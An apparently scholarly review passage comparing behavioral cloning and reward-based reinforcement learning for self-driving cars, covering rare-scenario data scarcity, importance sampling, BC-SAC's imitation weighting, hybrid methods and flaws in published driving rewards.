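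*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much reward labels can help when all the data come from an expert and the learner can assume nothing about the structure of the problem. If the total discounted reward of an episode is at most 1, then for any offline method, with or without labels, there is some problem on which the loss is at least of order |S|H/N. Cloning already achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps, and H is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is about 12.5 steps for a discount factor of 0.92.

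As in the previous section, cloning's loss comes only from states missing from the data. The reward labels describe only recorded states, so offline reinforcement learning has no information about the missing ones either, and both methods can only pick an action at random there. In a small grid-world experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that cloning did best when all the data came from the expert.

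A simulator helps even without a reward. In the previous section's example, knowing how actions change the state cut the worst-case expression from 22.5 to about 1.8. But Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, without a reward, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of |S|H/N, where N here is the number of episodes. That is 0.15 in the example. With a perfect simulator and a reward function, a learner with unlimited computation could work out the best action in every state without any demonstrations, so its loss would not depend on N. Most of the improvement in this comparison still comes from the simulator, although the comparison again ignores constants.

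### Critical states

Kumar and colleagues also identify conditions under which reward labels do help, even with data from an expert or near-expert. They call a state non-critical if it offers many actions that are almost as good as the best one, while the remaining actions are clearly worse. Formally, each good action satisfies

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ ε/H, with the maximum over all actions a′

where Q is the value under the best possible policy and ε is a small tolerance. The other actions fall short by a larger gap, Δ(s). On an open motorway, for example, dozens of slightly different steering and speed choices are fine. In the last second before a cut-in closes the gap, perhaps only hard braking works, so that state is critical.

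The result applies when every policy spends at most a fraction 1/H of its time in critical states, or about one step per effective horizon. If the other states have enough good actions, some offline reinforcement learning algorithms can outperform cloning. These algorithms use the labels to find actions that are good enough and settle on those, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact mix of actions from a limited sample. The two approaches perform equally well in critical states, so the gain comes entirely from the non-critical ones.

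This is close to the opposite of what would support the trade-off. The proof assumes the data contain every action in every state at least a minimum number of times, which rules out a scenario with no recordings. The benefit also arises in forgiving driving situations, which do not include dangerous cut-ins. The result shows that rewards can add something to demonstrations, but not that they add more when demonstrations are scarce.

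The paper's robot experiments are more useful here because some of the data included mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained policies for simulated manipulation tasks on equal amounts of data from a scripted expert and from a noisier version of it, which often failed. They tuned the offline reinforcement learning method without further trials on the task. The success rates were:

| Task (the study's label) | Cloning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, expert data | Offline reinforcement learning, noisy data |
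|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| close-open-grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

Without the tuning, offline reinforcement learning on expert data did no better than cloning overall. On noisy data it did far better, most likely because the labels now distinguished actions that led to success from those that led to failure, and the failures covered more states. Developers cannot have a driving fleet crash on purpose to collect such failures, but they can generate as many crashes as they want in a simulator.

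### The curse of rarity

The simulator helps only if the rare scenario occurs in it. If a policy trains in simulated traffic as uneventful as real traffic, a one-in-a-million event occurs about once in a million simulated drives, or rollouts. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider this rarity the central difficulty of self-driving. They argue that imitation may fail in safety-critical scenarios because the data are missing, and that reinforcement learning also suffers because its learning signal is mostly noise.

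Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the average reward. They estimate it by averaging over a batch of rollouts. If an event occurs in one in a million rollouts, 99% of batches of 10,000 rollouts contain no example of it.

The batches contain plenty of ordinary driving, which adds random variation. Suppose each rollout contributes a number of typical size 1 to the average. Contributions from ordinary driving are as often positive as negative and cancel out in the long run, while each rollout with the rare event contributes +1. If the event occurs once in a million rollouts, the true average is 10⁻⁶. The random error in an average of n rollouts is about 1/√n, so it takes about 10¹² rollouts to reduce the error to the size of the true average. If training sets the contributions from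 ordinary driving to zero, the only remaining randomness is in how often the event occurs, and about a million rollouts achieve the same accuracy.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove that if a fraction ρ of the samples is critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that uses only the critical samples. The theorem assumes that ordinary samples contribute nothing on average, and that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical. The second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, so the variance grows tenfold when critical samples become ten times less frequent.

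They also point out that the problem gets worse as training succeeds, because a policy that has learned to avoid most collisions has fewer left to learn from.

*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) reports the same difficulty in experiments where an agent has to choose a partner to cooperate with and most candidates are not interested. When willing partners were rare, gradient methods had trouble finding the best policy. An evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total score, was unaffected by the rarity. But comparing total scores doesn't help when nearly all the rollouts pass without the rare event.

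Liu and Feng's objection concerns plain averages over samples. It has less force against temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated values of the states that follow it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that a version of this method can estimate quantities related to rare events far more efficiently than plain averaging, at least in Markov chains with finitely many states. For example, if a crash requires three successive mishaps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the full sequence occurs about once in a million tries, but a learner can estimate the probability of each mishap from a few thousand examples and combine the results. This works only if the intermediate states recur often enough, and it evaluates a fixed policy without directly improving it.

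### Making the rare scenario common in training

The most direct reply to the objection is to start every episode in the rare scenario, as Salimans and Chen started theirs from states in their recording. If each rollout begins two seconds before a cut-in, the policy gets the same amount of practice with cut-ins however rare they are on the road. But it then trains in a world where cut-ins happen all the time. It might learn to brake whenever a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, although nearly all such drifts on the road are harmless.

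Importance sampling addresses this by making rare events more frequent in the simulator and giving each of them less weight. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, apply it to events such as a failed link in a computer network. If the true probability of the event at a given step is ε and the simulator uses ε̂ instead, the weights are

ε/ε̂ if the event occurs, and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it does not

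If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring and the simulator produces it half the time, the weights are 0.000002 for steps with the event and about 2 for steps without it. The weighted average equals the true average, even though the learner sees the event in half of its steps. The method also adjusts the simulated rate, ε̂, during training so that the event occurs in proportion to its contribution to the value of the state. If the event carries a penalty of a million units and an ordinary step a penalty of one, both contribute about one unit on average, and the best simulated rate is about one half.

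Frank and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values, but their method only evaluates a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022), a system for deciding when to move computing tasks between servers that may fail, uses the same weights in Q-learning, which also improves the policy.

Two of the method's assumptions are hard to meet in driving. It treats the event as independent of the agent's actions. This fits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van reasonably well, but not cut-ins, which happen more often when a car leaves a long gap in front of it. The method also requires the event's true probability, ε. A developer who has seen an event once in a million recordings can say with 95% confidence only that its frequency is between about 0.03 and 5.6 in a million.

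Importance sampling is harder still when the danger builds up over many steps, because a rollout's weight is the product of one ratio per step, and a few rollouts can carry nearly all the weight. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used an adaptive version to test a driving policy on a simulated motorway. Ordinary sampling needs about 1/(pδ²) rollouts to estimate a probability p with a relative error of δ, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10%. The adaptive method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling, a real improvement but a small one compared with a factor of a million.

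Dense reinforcement learning instead removes the noise that ordinary driving adds to training. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) first compute how likely each state is to lead to a crash within a short time, such as one second. They then delete the uncritical states from the training data and connect the critical ones, so that the reward at the end of an episode passes back only through them. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and earned a reward of +20 whenever the car crashed. The method removed 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of the steps. Training on the remaining data worked, while ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress.

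This is good evidence that noise was the obstacle, but the network was learning to cause crashes, and Feng and colleagues leave training safer drivers to future work. An attacker causes more crashes as it improves and so has more to learn from, whereas a driver has fewer crashes to learn from as it gets safer. Trained attackers could help by creating near misses for a driving policy to practise on. In a related experiment on a two-lane motorway, they raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test.

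Dense learning also needs a reliable way to tell which states are critical. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, treat this as a rare-event problem, with more than 10,000 harmless samples for each critical one. They report that existing predictors tend to either raise too many false alarms or miss real dangers. Their three-stage method did better, but they tested it on a simulated moon lander and a two-legged walker, which are much simpler than traffic. Liu and Feng add that training on crashes alone may not be enough. The policy also needs near misses it handled well, so that the gradient reflects successful responses as well as failures.

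The curse of rarity therefore makes premise 3 false only when the policy encounters the scenario in training as often as it occurs on the road. Where developers can deliberately add the scenario to the simulator, the reward's guidance need not weaken as the scenario becomes rarer on the road.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model, meant purely as an illustration, shows what this implies for premise 4, that the reward's marginal value rises as frequency falls. Suppose that imitation handles a scenario correctly if the N demonstrations contain at least one example of it, and otherwise fails. Its failure probability is then (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that the data contain no example. Suppose also that a policy trained with a reward fails with a fixed probability f, however rare the scenario is. The reward's value per encounter with the scenario is

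V(p) = (1 − p)ᴺ − f

This rises as p falls. It is zero when (1 − p)ᴺ = f, which gives

p = 1 − f^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/f)/N

For f = 0.05, ln(1/f) is about 3, so the reward-trained policy is better once the expected number of examples falls below three. With a million demonstrations, the results are:

| Frequency p | Expected examples | Imitation fails | Reward-trained policy fails | Failures prevented per 100 encounters | Failures prevented per billion stretches of driving |
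|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.005% | 5% | −5 | −500 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 37% | 5% | 32 | 318 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 85 | 85 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 99% | 5% | 94 | 9 |

Premise 4 holds in the fifth column but not in the last one, which multiplies the value per encounter by the number of encounters. If we ignore f, this weighted value is p(1 − p)ᴺ, the scenario's contribution to the missing mass. It peaks at p = 1/(N + 1), where the data is expected to contain about one example of the scenario. Including f = 0.05 moves the peak slightly, to about 0.88/N.

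A developer with limited time should therefore work on scenarios near the peak first, unless the rarer ones are much worse. Each failure in a scenario at 10⁻⁸ would have to do about 34 times as much harm as one in a scenario at 10⁻⁶ to justify the same effort. That is plausible if the rarer failure kills a pedestrian and the more common one dents a bumper. However, this calculation assumes that each scenario is worked on separately, and a general reward for avoiding collisions might improve driving in many rare scenarios at once.

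More data lowers the crossover but does not eliminate it. With ten million demonstrations, it drops from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, so a reward that was worth adding for a particular scenario may stop being worth it as the fleet grows.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that f stays the same however small p is. This requires a realistic simulator, a correct reward, and some way to put the scenario into the simulator. At p = 10⁻⁷, a million demonstrations will probably contain no example to start from, so the argument about one recording and many attempts doesn't apply. Someone has to think of the scenario and build it, or a search, such as one using Feng and colleagues' trained attackers, has to find it.

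The next table omits f and compares three ways of supplying the scenario. In the first, the developer can build the scenario even if no one has recorded it. In the second, the policy practises in 100 million rollouts, where the scenario occurs at its natural frequency, and can learn it from one encounter. In the third, the developer can start only from recorded examples. The reward-trained policy needs one example, while imitation needs ten.

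| Frequency p | Developer builds the scenario | Practice at natural frequency | Practice from recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 37 | 37 | 63 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99 | 62 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

The numbers are failures prevented per 100 encounters. The reward's value keeps rising as frequency falls only when the developer can build the scenario. When practice starts from recordings, the value peaks at about four expected examples, then falls almost to zero as examples become scarcer. If imitation also needed only one example, the reward would have no advantage when practice starts from recordings. Premise 4 is therefore safest for scenarios that are scarce but present in the data, and for absent ones that a developer can foresee.

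The model also assumes that imitation always fails without an example. If imitation can handle 80% of unseen scenarios, as it might with an oddly painted truck, the crossover falls from three expected examples to about 1.4. If it handles 95% or more, the reward-trained policy is never better. But imitation may also need several examples, and if it needs ten, the crossover rises to about 15.7.

Finally, in the model, imitation always succeeds once it has an example. The lane-keeping failures at the end of the previous section show that this can be wrong even in the most common scenario. If imitation still failed in 8% of busy left turns after training on thousands of them, a reward-trained policy that failed in 5% would be better, and its advantage would not come from a shortage of demonstrations.

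The model gives a strong reason to keep imitation where it works well. In a scenario that occurs in one of every hundred stretches of driving, replacing a nearly perfect imitation policy with one that fails 5% of the time would add 500,000 failures per billion stretches. The same replacement would prevent only 318 failures in the scenario with a frequency of 10⁻⁶.

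## Combining both signals in one training objective

Given these figures, a developer would want a policy that imitates where recordings are plentiful and relies on the reward where they are scarce. Sorting scenarios by hand would be slow and somewhat arbitrary, since "rare" has different meanings. BC-SAC, the method of Lu and colleagues, doesn't require this sorting because the balance between its imitation and reward signals in each state depends on the data.

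### How BC-SAC trains a policy

BC-SAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC trains an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy drives in a simulator, and the system stores the state, action, reward and next state at every step.
2. The critic learns from the stored steps. Its estimate of Q(s, a) moves towards the target R(s, a) + γ E[ Q̄(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′) ]. Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action the policy would take there, and Q̄ is a copy of the critic that the update leaves unchanged.
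3. The actor shifts probability towards actions with a high Q. Its objective also includes the entropy H, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly, so the policy keeps trying alternatives.

BC-SAC keeps the critic's update and adds the cloning objective to the actor's:

maximise over π:  E[ Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s)) ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first average is over the policy's own states and actions, and the second is over the demonstrations. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. The recordings contain positions rather than steering commands, so Lu and colleagues infer the expert's actions with a simple vehicle model. At each step, they choose the steering and acceleration that would bring the car's corners closest to their next recorded position.

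The reward covers only safety and is the sum of two terms, with distances in metres:

R_collision = min(d_collision − 1.0, 0)

R_off-road = clip(−1.0 − d_edge, −2.0, 0)

Here, d_collision is the distance to the nearest other vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the road edge, negative on the road and positive off it. The clip function keeps the result between −2 and 0. The one-metre offsets make the penalties begin before the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road. A car 0.4 metres from its neighbour and 0.5 metres inside the road edge receives −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, while a car more than a metre from both receives 0. In Lu and colleagues' tests, this graded reward led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or road departure.

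A parked car can get the best possible score under a reward that only penalises danger, so the incentive to make progress has to come from the cloning term.

In practice, Lu and colleagues alternate between the two objectives, making eight reinforcement updates for every imitation update. The learning rate, which scales each change to the network, is 0.0001 for reinforcement and 0.00005 for imitation. With plain gradient steps, this schedule would amount to λ = 0.00005 / (8 × 0.0001), or 1/16. This is only a rough guide, because many training algorithms rescale each gradient before applying it.

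### Which signal dominates in a given state

Let d_D(s) be the density of demonstrations at state s, and d_π(s) the density of the policy's own visits. The part of the objective that concerns this one state is

d_π(s) · { E[Q(s, a)] + H(π(· | s)) } + λ · d_D(s) · E[log π(a | s)]

where the last average is over the expert's actions in s. Dividing everything by d_π(s) doesn't change which policy is best there. Imitation then has a weight, relative to reward, of roughly

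w = λ × d_D(s) / d_π(s)

Suppose the policy must choose between braking (A) and holding speed (B). Braking has a Q that is 2 units higher, but the demonstrators held speed. If x is the probability of A, the best x satisfies

log[ x / (1 − x) ] = 2 − w / (1 − x)

| Weight of imitation, w | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.0003 |

Without demonstrations, only the entropy term stops the policy from braking every time. At w = 10, the policy almost never brakes, even though braking still earns a higher reward.

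Now let λ be 1. In ordinary car-following, the policy and the recordings visit the same states about equally often, so w is about 1. A state very close to another car's bumper might make up one in ten million recorded steps but one in 100,000 simulated steps, so w is 0.01 and the probability of braking is 0.87. The reward mainly determines the policy's action in that state, and nobody has to label the state as rare.

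However, the formula applies to states, while the trade-off is about scenarios. BC-SAC's simulated drives begin in recorded scenes. If cut-ins make up a millionth of the recordings, they also make up about a millionth of the simulated driving, so the two densities shrink together. At the start of a cut-in, w is therefore about λ, as in ordinary driving, and it falls when the policy departs from the recorded paths.

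Scenario frequency still matters, but less directly. Among 10,000 recorded cut-ins, some drivers will have braked late, so the demonstrations cover some of the states close to the other car's bumper. A single recording covers only one path, and most states the policy reaches in training will lie away from it. A developer can also lower w by simulating cut-ins more often without repeating their demonstrations. Simulating them 100 times as often reduces w to about λ/100.

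w also has an upper limit, because Lu and colleagues use the demonstrations in the reinforcement updates too. If demonstrations make up a share μ of the data for those updates, w cannot exceed λ/μ. With a share of one half, the weight on imitation is therefore at most 2λ.

### Shared parameters and a hand-set weight

The calculation assumes that the policy can adjust its behavior in each state separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update for common scenarios also changes what the policy does in rare ones. In an extreme case, the network cannot distinguish two states and must give both the same probability of braking. Suppose that 99.9% of the policy's practice is in a common state where braking and holding speed earn the same reward and demonstrators held speed. The other 0.1% is in a rare state with no demonstrations, where braking earns 2 more units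 of reward. With λ = 1, the best shared probability of braking is 0.22, although the best probability for the rare state alone is 0.88. Real networks can usually separate the two states to some extent, and sharing parameters can also help if the response learned in the common scenario is right for the rare one.

*IN-RIL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this conflict in robot learning. The method also inserts one imitation update after several reinforcement updates. It either removes the conflicting part of the gradients or applies the reinforcement updates to a separate network that corrects the imitated action. On a simulated task in which robot arms transport an object, the method raised the success rate of an existing algorithm from 12% to 88%. The paper's theory suggests that the best ratio of reinforcement to imitation updates changes during training and is higher when the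 gradients oppose each other. But the theory assumes that the demonstrations cover the relevant states reasonably well, so it does not apply to scenarios with almost no demonstrations.

The other weakness is the choice of λ, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is still heuristic. In their tests, a balance between the two terms worked best. A good value also depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward in the braking example raises the probability of A at w = 1 from 0.50 to 0.69, even though the data are the same.

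Some methods adjust the weight on imitation automatically. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated race cars to drive fast while staying close to the style of professional drivers. It raises the imitation weight when the policy's similarity to those drivers falls below a set minimum. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well the learner would have done from rewards alone, and raises the teacher's weight if the learner is doing better than that.

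Neither solution is aimed at rare scenarios. Ju and colleagues replace λ with a threshold on the policy's average similarity to the expert, and someone still has to choose that threshold. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, behaving nothing like the expert in one step per million lowers the average by at most a millionth. TGRL has the same problem because it compares overall performance.

### Penalties, schedules and filters

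A common alternative to the cloning term is a penalty for straying from a pre-trained policy π₀, usually one that learned by imitation. The reward at each step becomes

R(s, a) − α · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. BC-SAC's cloning term acts only in recorded states, whereas this penalty acts in every state the policy visits, including those where π₀ is only guessing.

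That does little harm if π₀ is suitably uncertain. In the braking example with α = 1 (and no separate entropy term), a π₀ that gives each action 50% leads to a 0.88 probability of braking, the same as with no demonstrations. But if π₀ gives holding speed 99%, the probability falls to 0.07, even if no recording supports that confidence.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this kind of false confidence in cloned policies that output an average action and a variance. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. The pull towards π₀'s action is proportional to 1/σ₀², where σ₀ is the standard deviation of π₀'s actions. If σ₀ drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the pull becomes 100 times stronger, in the states where π₀ has the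 least data. Setting a minimum variance would prevent the most extreme gradients, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards a poor guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and their policies then did much better. The penalty can therefore work in rare states if π₀ is uncertain there.

Another option is to reduce the imitation weight over time, as DAPG does. After 90 training rounds, less than 1% of the original weight remains. This lets the policy depart from the demonstrations in rare states, but it also removes their influence in common ones, where imitation was working well. *SCAPE* (2021), which studies robots that control their own stiffness, notes that it is unclear how fast the weight should fall, and that the policy can still copy bad demonstrations while the weight is falling.

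The Q-filter deals with bad demonstrations directly. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, apply the cloning loss only where the critic gives the demonstrator's action a higher value than the policy's own:

Q(s, a_demo) > Q(s, π(s))

In the experiments, a simulated robot arm was trained with 100 demonstrations per task. Only seven succeeded in the task of sliding a puck to a target, yet the full method learned it about twice as fast as a strong method without demonstrations. In the braking example, the filter would drop the demonstrators' choice once the policy preferred braking, however large w was.

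In a state with no demonstrations, the filter has no effect because there is nothing to clone. It matters more when a rare scenario has one or two recordings and the driver handled them badly. But the critic has also been trained on little data from that scenario, so it may reject a good demonstration or keep a bad one. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the filter with a smoothly decreasing weight when demonstrations were few and imperfect. The filter did worse in every test, possibly because the critic's early mistakes weakened the demonstrations' guidance. *SCAPE* adds that the filter's abrupt switching can make the gradients oscillate.

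*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) comes closest to choosing between imitation and reward state by state. Its method, ADVISOR, measures how much a policy trained only by imitation still differs from its teacher in each state. The learner imitates where the difference is small and relies mostly on reward elsewhere. ADVISOR is designed for cases where the teacher uses information that the learner lacks. It needs the teacher's action in every state the learner visits, which a fixed set of driving recordings cannot provide.

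### Separate policies for rare cases

Separate networks keep common scenarios from overriding rare ones. Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues (2022), in *DeFIX*, first trained a driving policy in the CARLA simulator to imitate a rule-based autopilot. They then looked for places where it failed, rebuilt one as a short training scenario in which a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and trained a second policy there with a reward. A classifier chooses which of the two policies drives at each step.

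On the longer test routes, the imitation policy completed 75% of the distance on average and the combined system completed 90%. The reward-trained policy completed only 5%, but this is a poor test of reinforcement learning in general, since that policy had trained on a single scenario. The combined system got past all six blocked-lane situations on the map, whereas the imitation policy and the autopilot failed in all of them.

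That last detail suggests that more demonstrations would not have helped, because the autopilot didn't know how to overtake the stationary vehicle either. So a reward can be valuable because the demonstrator is incompetent, however many recordings there are. The design also moves the coverage problem to the classifier, which has to recognise a rare scenario before the right policy can take over. Dagdanov and colleagues tested on the map they had used for training, so their results don't show how well the classifier would recognise rare scenarios on other maps.

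Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, trained an "aggressive" and a "timid" policy by imitation and used reinforcement learning only to choose between them. In five near-accident scenarios, including an unprotected left turn with a hidden oncoming car, the combined policy collided about as rarely as the timid one and finished faster. A simple reward that penalised time and collisions was enough because both policies already drove smoothly. But the controller can only select behaviour that one of the two policies has learned, so if avoiding a crash in a rare state takes a hard swerve that neither would make, reinforcement learning cannot add it.

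*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an imitation branch and a reinforcement branch in parallel. The imitation branch proposes a trajectory, the reinforcement branch generates variations on it, and a learned model of the reward picks the final plan. On NAVSIM, a driving benchmark scored out of 100, the method reached 89.7, compared with 87.9 when the same imitation policy went through reinforcement learning afterwards.

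This gain may come from the branching tree that the parallel method uses to generate its variations, rather than from the separation. In a more generous test that took the best of six attempts, the method scored 93.3 with the tree but only 87.9 to 88.8 without it.

### How much of each signal worked best in RAD

The most direct evidence on the mix comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*. They trained a camera-based driving policy on 2,000 hours of human driving and then refined it in photorealistic reconstructions of recorded scenes. During this refinement, they varied the ratio of reinforcement to imitation updates and tested each version on 337 scenes that they had kept out of training:

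| Reinforcement : imitation updates | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.238 |
| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.345 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 0.274 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.257 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.323 |

The 4:1 mix had fewer collisions than imitation or reinforcement alone and stayed closer to the expert's path than reinforcement alone. It had about 30 collisions, far fewer than the 77 under pure imitation. The 8:1 mix had 42, but the difference between the two mixes could easily be chance. The result does not contradict BC-SAC's 8:1 schedule, because the effect of a ratio also depends on learning rates and the scale of the reward.

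The label "reinforcement alone" is also misleading for the second row, because that version had already learned from the 2,000 hours of demonstrations. RAD's reward also penalises the car for moving too far from the expert's path or pointing in a different direction. The ablation therefore measures the effect of adding more imitation to a policy and a reward that are already partly based on expert driving.

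If the trade-off holds, the best share of reinforcement should be higher in scenarios with few demonstrations than in common ones. RAD's results cannot show whether this is true, because Gao and colleagues chose all the scenes for reinforcement training and testing from dense traffic with a high risk of collision, and they reported a single average for each ratio.

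## When the reward is wrong and no demonstration corrects it

If a policy relies more on the reward where recordings are scarce, it also depends more on the reward being right there. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In states that the demonstrations don't cover, the reward largely determines what the policy learns.
2. A simple reward omits much of what makes driving good, and some of its penalties are wrong in unusual situations.
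3. In well-recorded scenarios, demonstrations fill the gaps and outweigh the wrong penalties.
4. So a mistake in the reward changes the policy's behaviour most where demonstrations are scarcest.

Lu and colleagues call designing a reward for good driving an open challenge, and they avoid it by letting imitation guide the policy while the reward covers only safety. But they write that the policy relies mainly on the reward outside the demonstrated states, so imitation can't make up for what the reward leaves out there.

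In the braking example from the previous section, suppose the demonstrators were right to hold speed, perhaps because a van was close behind, and the reward wrongly favours braking. The policy then makes the wrong choice 0.03% of the time with an imitation weight of 10, but 88% of the time with no demonstrations.

This conclusion applies to each encounter with a scenario, so a mistake in a very rare one may still do little harm in total. It fails if the policy can generalise from similar recordings, or if the reward is right in the rare scenario. How often a simple reward is right in rare scenarios is easier to judge from particular cases.

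### An ambulance, a runaway truck and a stop on a motorway

Under Lu and colleagues' safety reward, touching a vehicle costs 1 per step and being a metre or more off the road costs 2.

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car on a narrow road. An experienced driver pulls onto the shoulder and stops to let it pass. If the road edge on the map lies between the lane and the shoulder, waiting a metre beyond that edge gives a reward of −2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.92, a long wait has a value of about −2/(1 − 0.92) = −25. Staying in the lane with the ambulance stuck two metres behind has a value of 0, so the policy would learn to block it. If the shoulder is mapped as part of the road, both choices have a value of 0 and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

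Log replay could hide this mistake. A recorded ambulance would follow its original path and hit a car that stayed in the lane, so the collision penalty might teach the policy to move aside. But a real ambulance would brake, and the policy would have learned only to avoid being hit.

Suppose a runaway truck is coming towards the car in the car's own lane. An experienced driver crosses the solid line if the next lane is clear. The safety reward correctly permits this because it has no term for lane markings, but that also means it does nothing to keep the car on its own side of an empty road. If the only way out is over the verge, the reward wrongly scores a collision above an escape of the same duration. It penalises being a metre off the road twice as heavily per step as touching the truck, whatever the truck's mass or speed.

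On a motorway, an experienced driver keeps pace with the traffic and stops in a live lane only when there is no alternative. A stationary car, however, gets the maximum reward of 0 until another vehicle comes within a metre. Discounting also means that a collision from behind ten seconds after the car stops lowers the value of stopping by only 0.92¹⁵⁰, or about four millionths, of the full penalty. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise drove at close to zero speed. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a policy trained without imitation slows down in an intersection and another vehicle hits it from behind. They found that adding a small reward for progress to BC-SAC made the car cover clearly more distance without much loss of safety, while a large one made performance worse.

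### Faults in published rewards

Researchers had documented such problems before Waymo's paper. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* presents eight checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four shows that something is wrong with the reward, and failing any of the other four is a warning. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. Nine of those ten gave enough information to compare the scores of whole drives.

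| Check | What it looks for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, not for results | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | Rankings that people would clearly reject | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of too many crashes | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
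| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that it counts twice | Example: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

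The risk check calculates how often a policy could crash before staying parked would score better. Suppose that a completed drive earns 1, a crash earns −10 and staying parked earns 0. The break-even probability p of completing the drive satisfies

p − 10(1 − p) = 0

so p = 10/11, or one crash for every ten completed drives. If each drive is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 105 km. Even the most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashed 4,666 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

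Lu and colleagues' reward errs in the other direction. Staying parked and completing a drive without a close approach both score 0, and any crash scores less. The break-even probability is therefore 1, which means parking has a higher expected score than any drive that carries risk.

The findings on shaping and on trial and error matter most for rare scenarios. One of the surveyed rewards penalised every lane change, which would discourage a driver from moving away from an erratic vehicle, such as the runaway truck. A designer who tunes a reward by watching the policy drive will probably notice if it never overtakes, but could easily miss a fault that appears once in a million drives.

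Later researchers ran into similar faults. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained policies in CARLA with a popular reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. Some policies learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed and the next red light soon came. Their replacement is much simpler:

reward = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (soft penalties) − T

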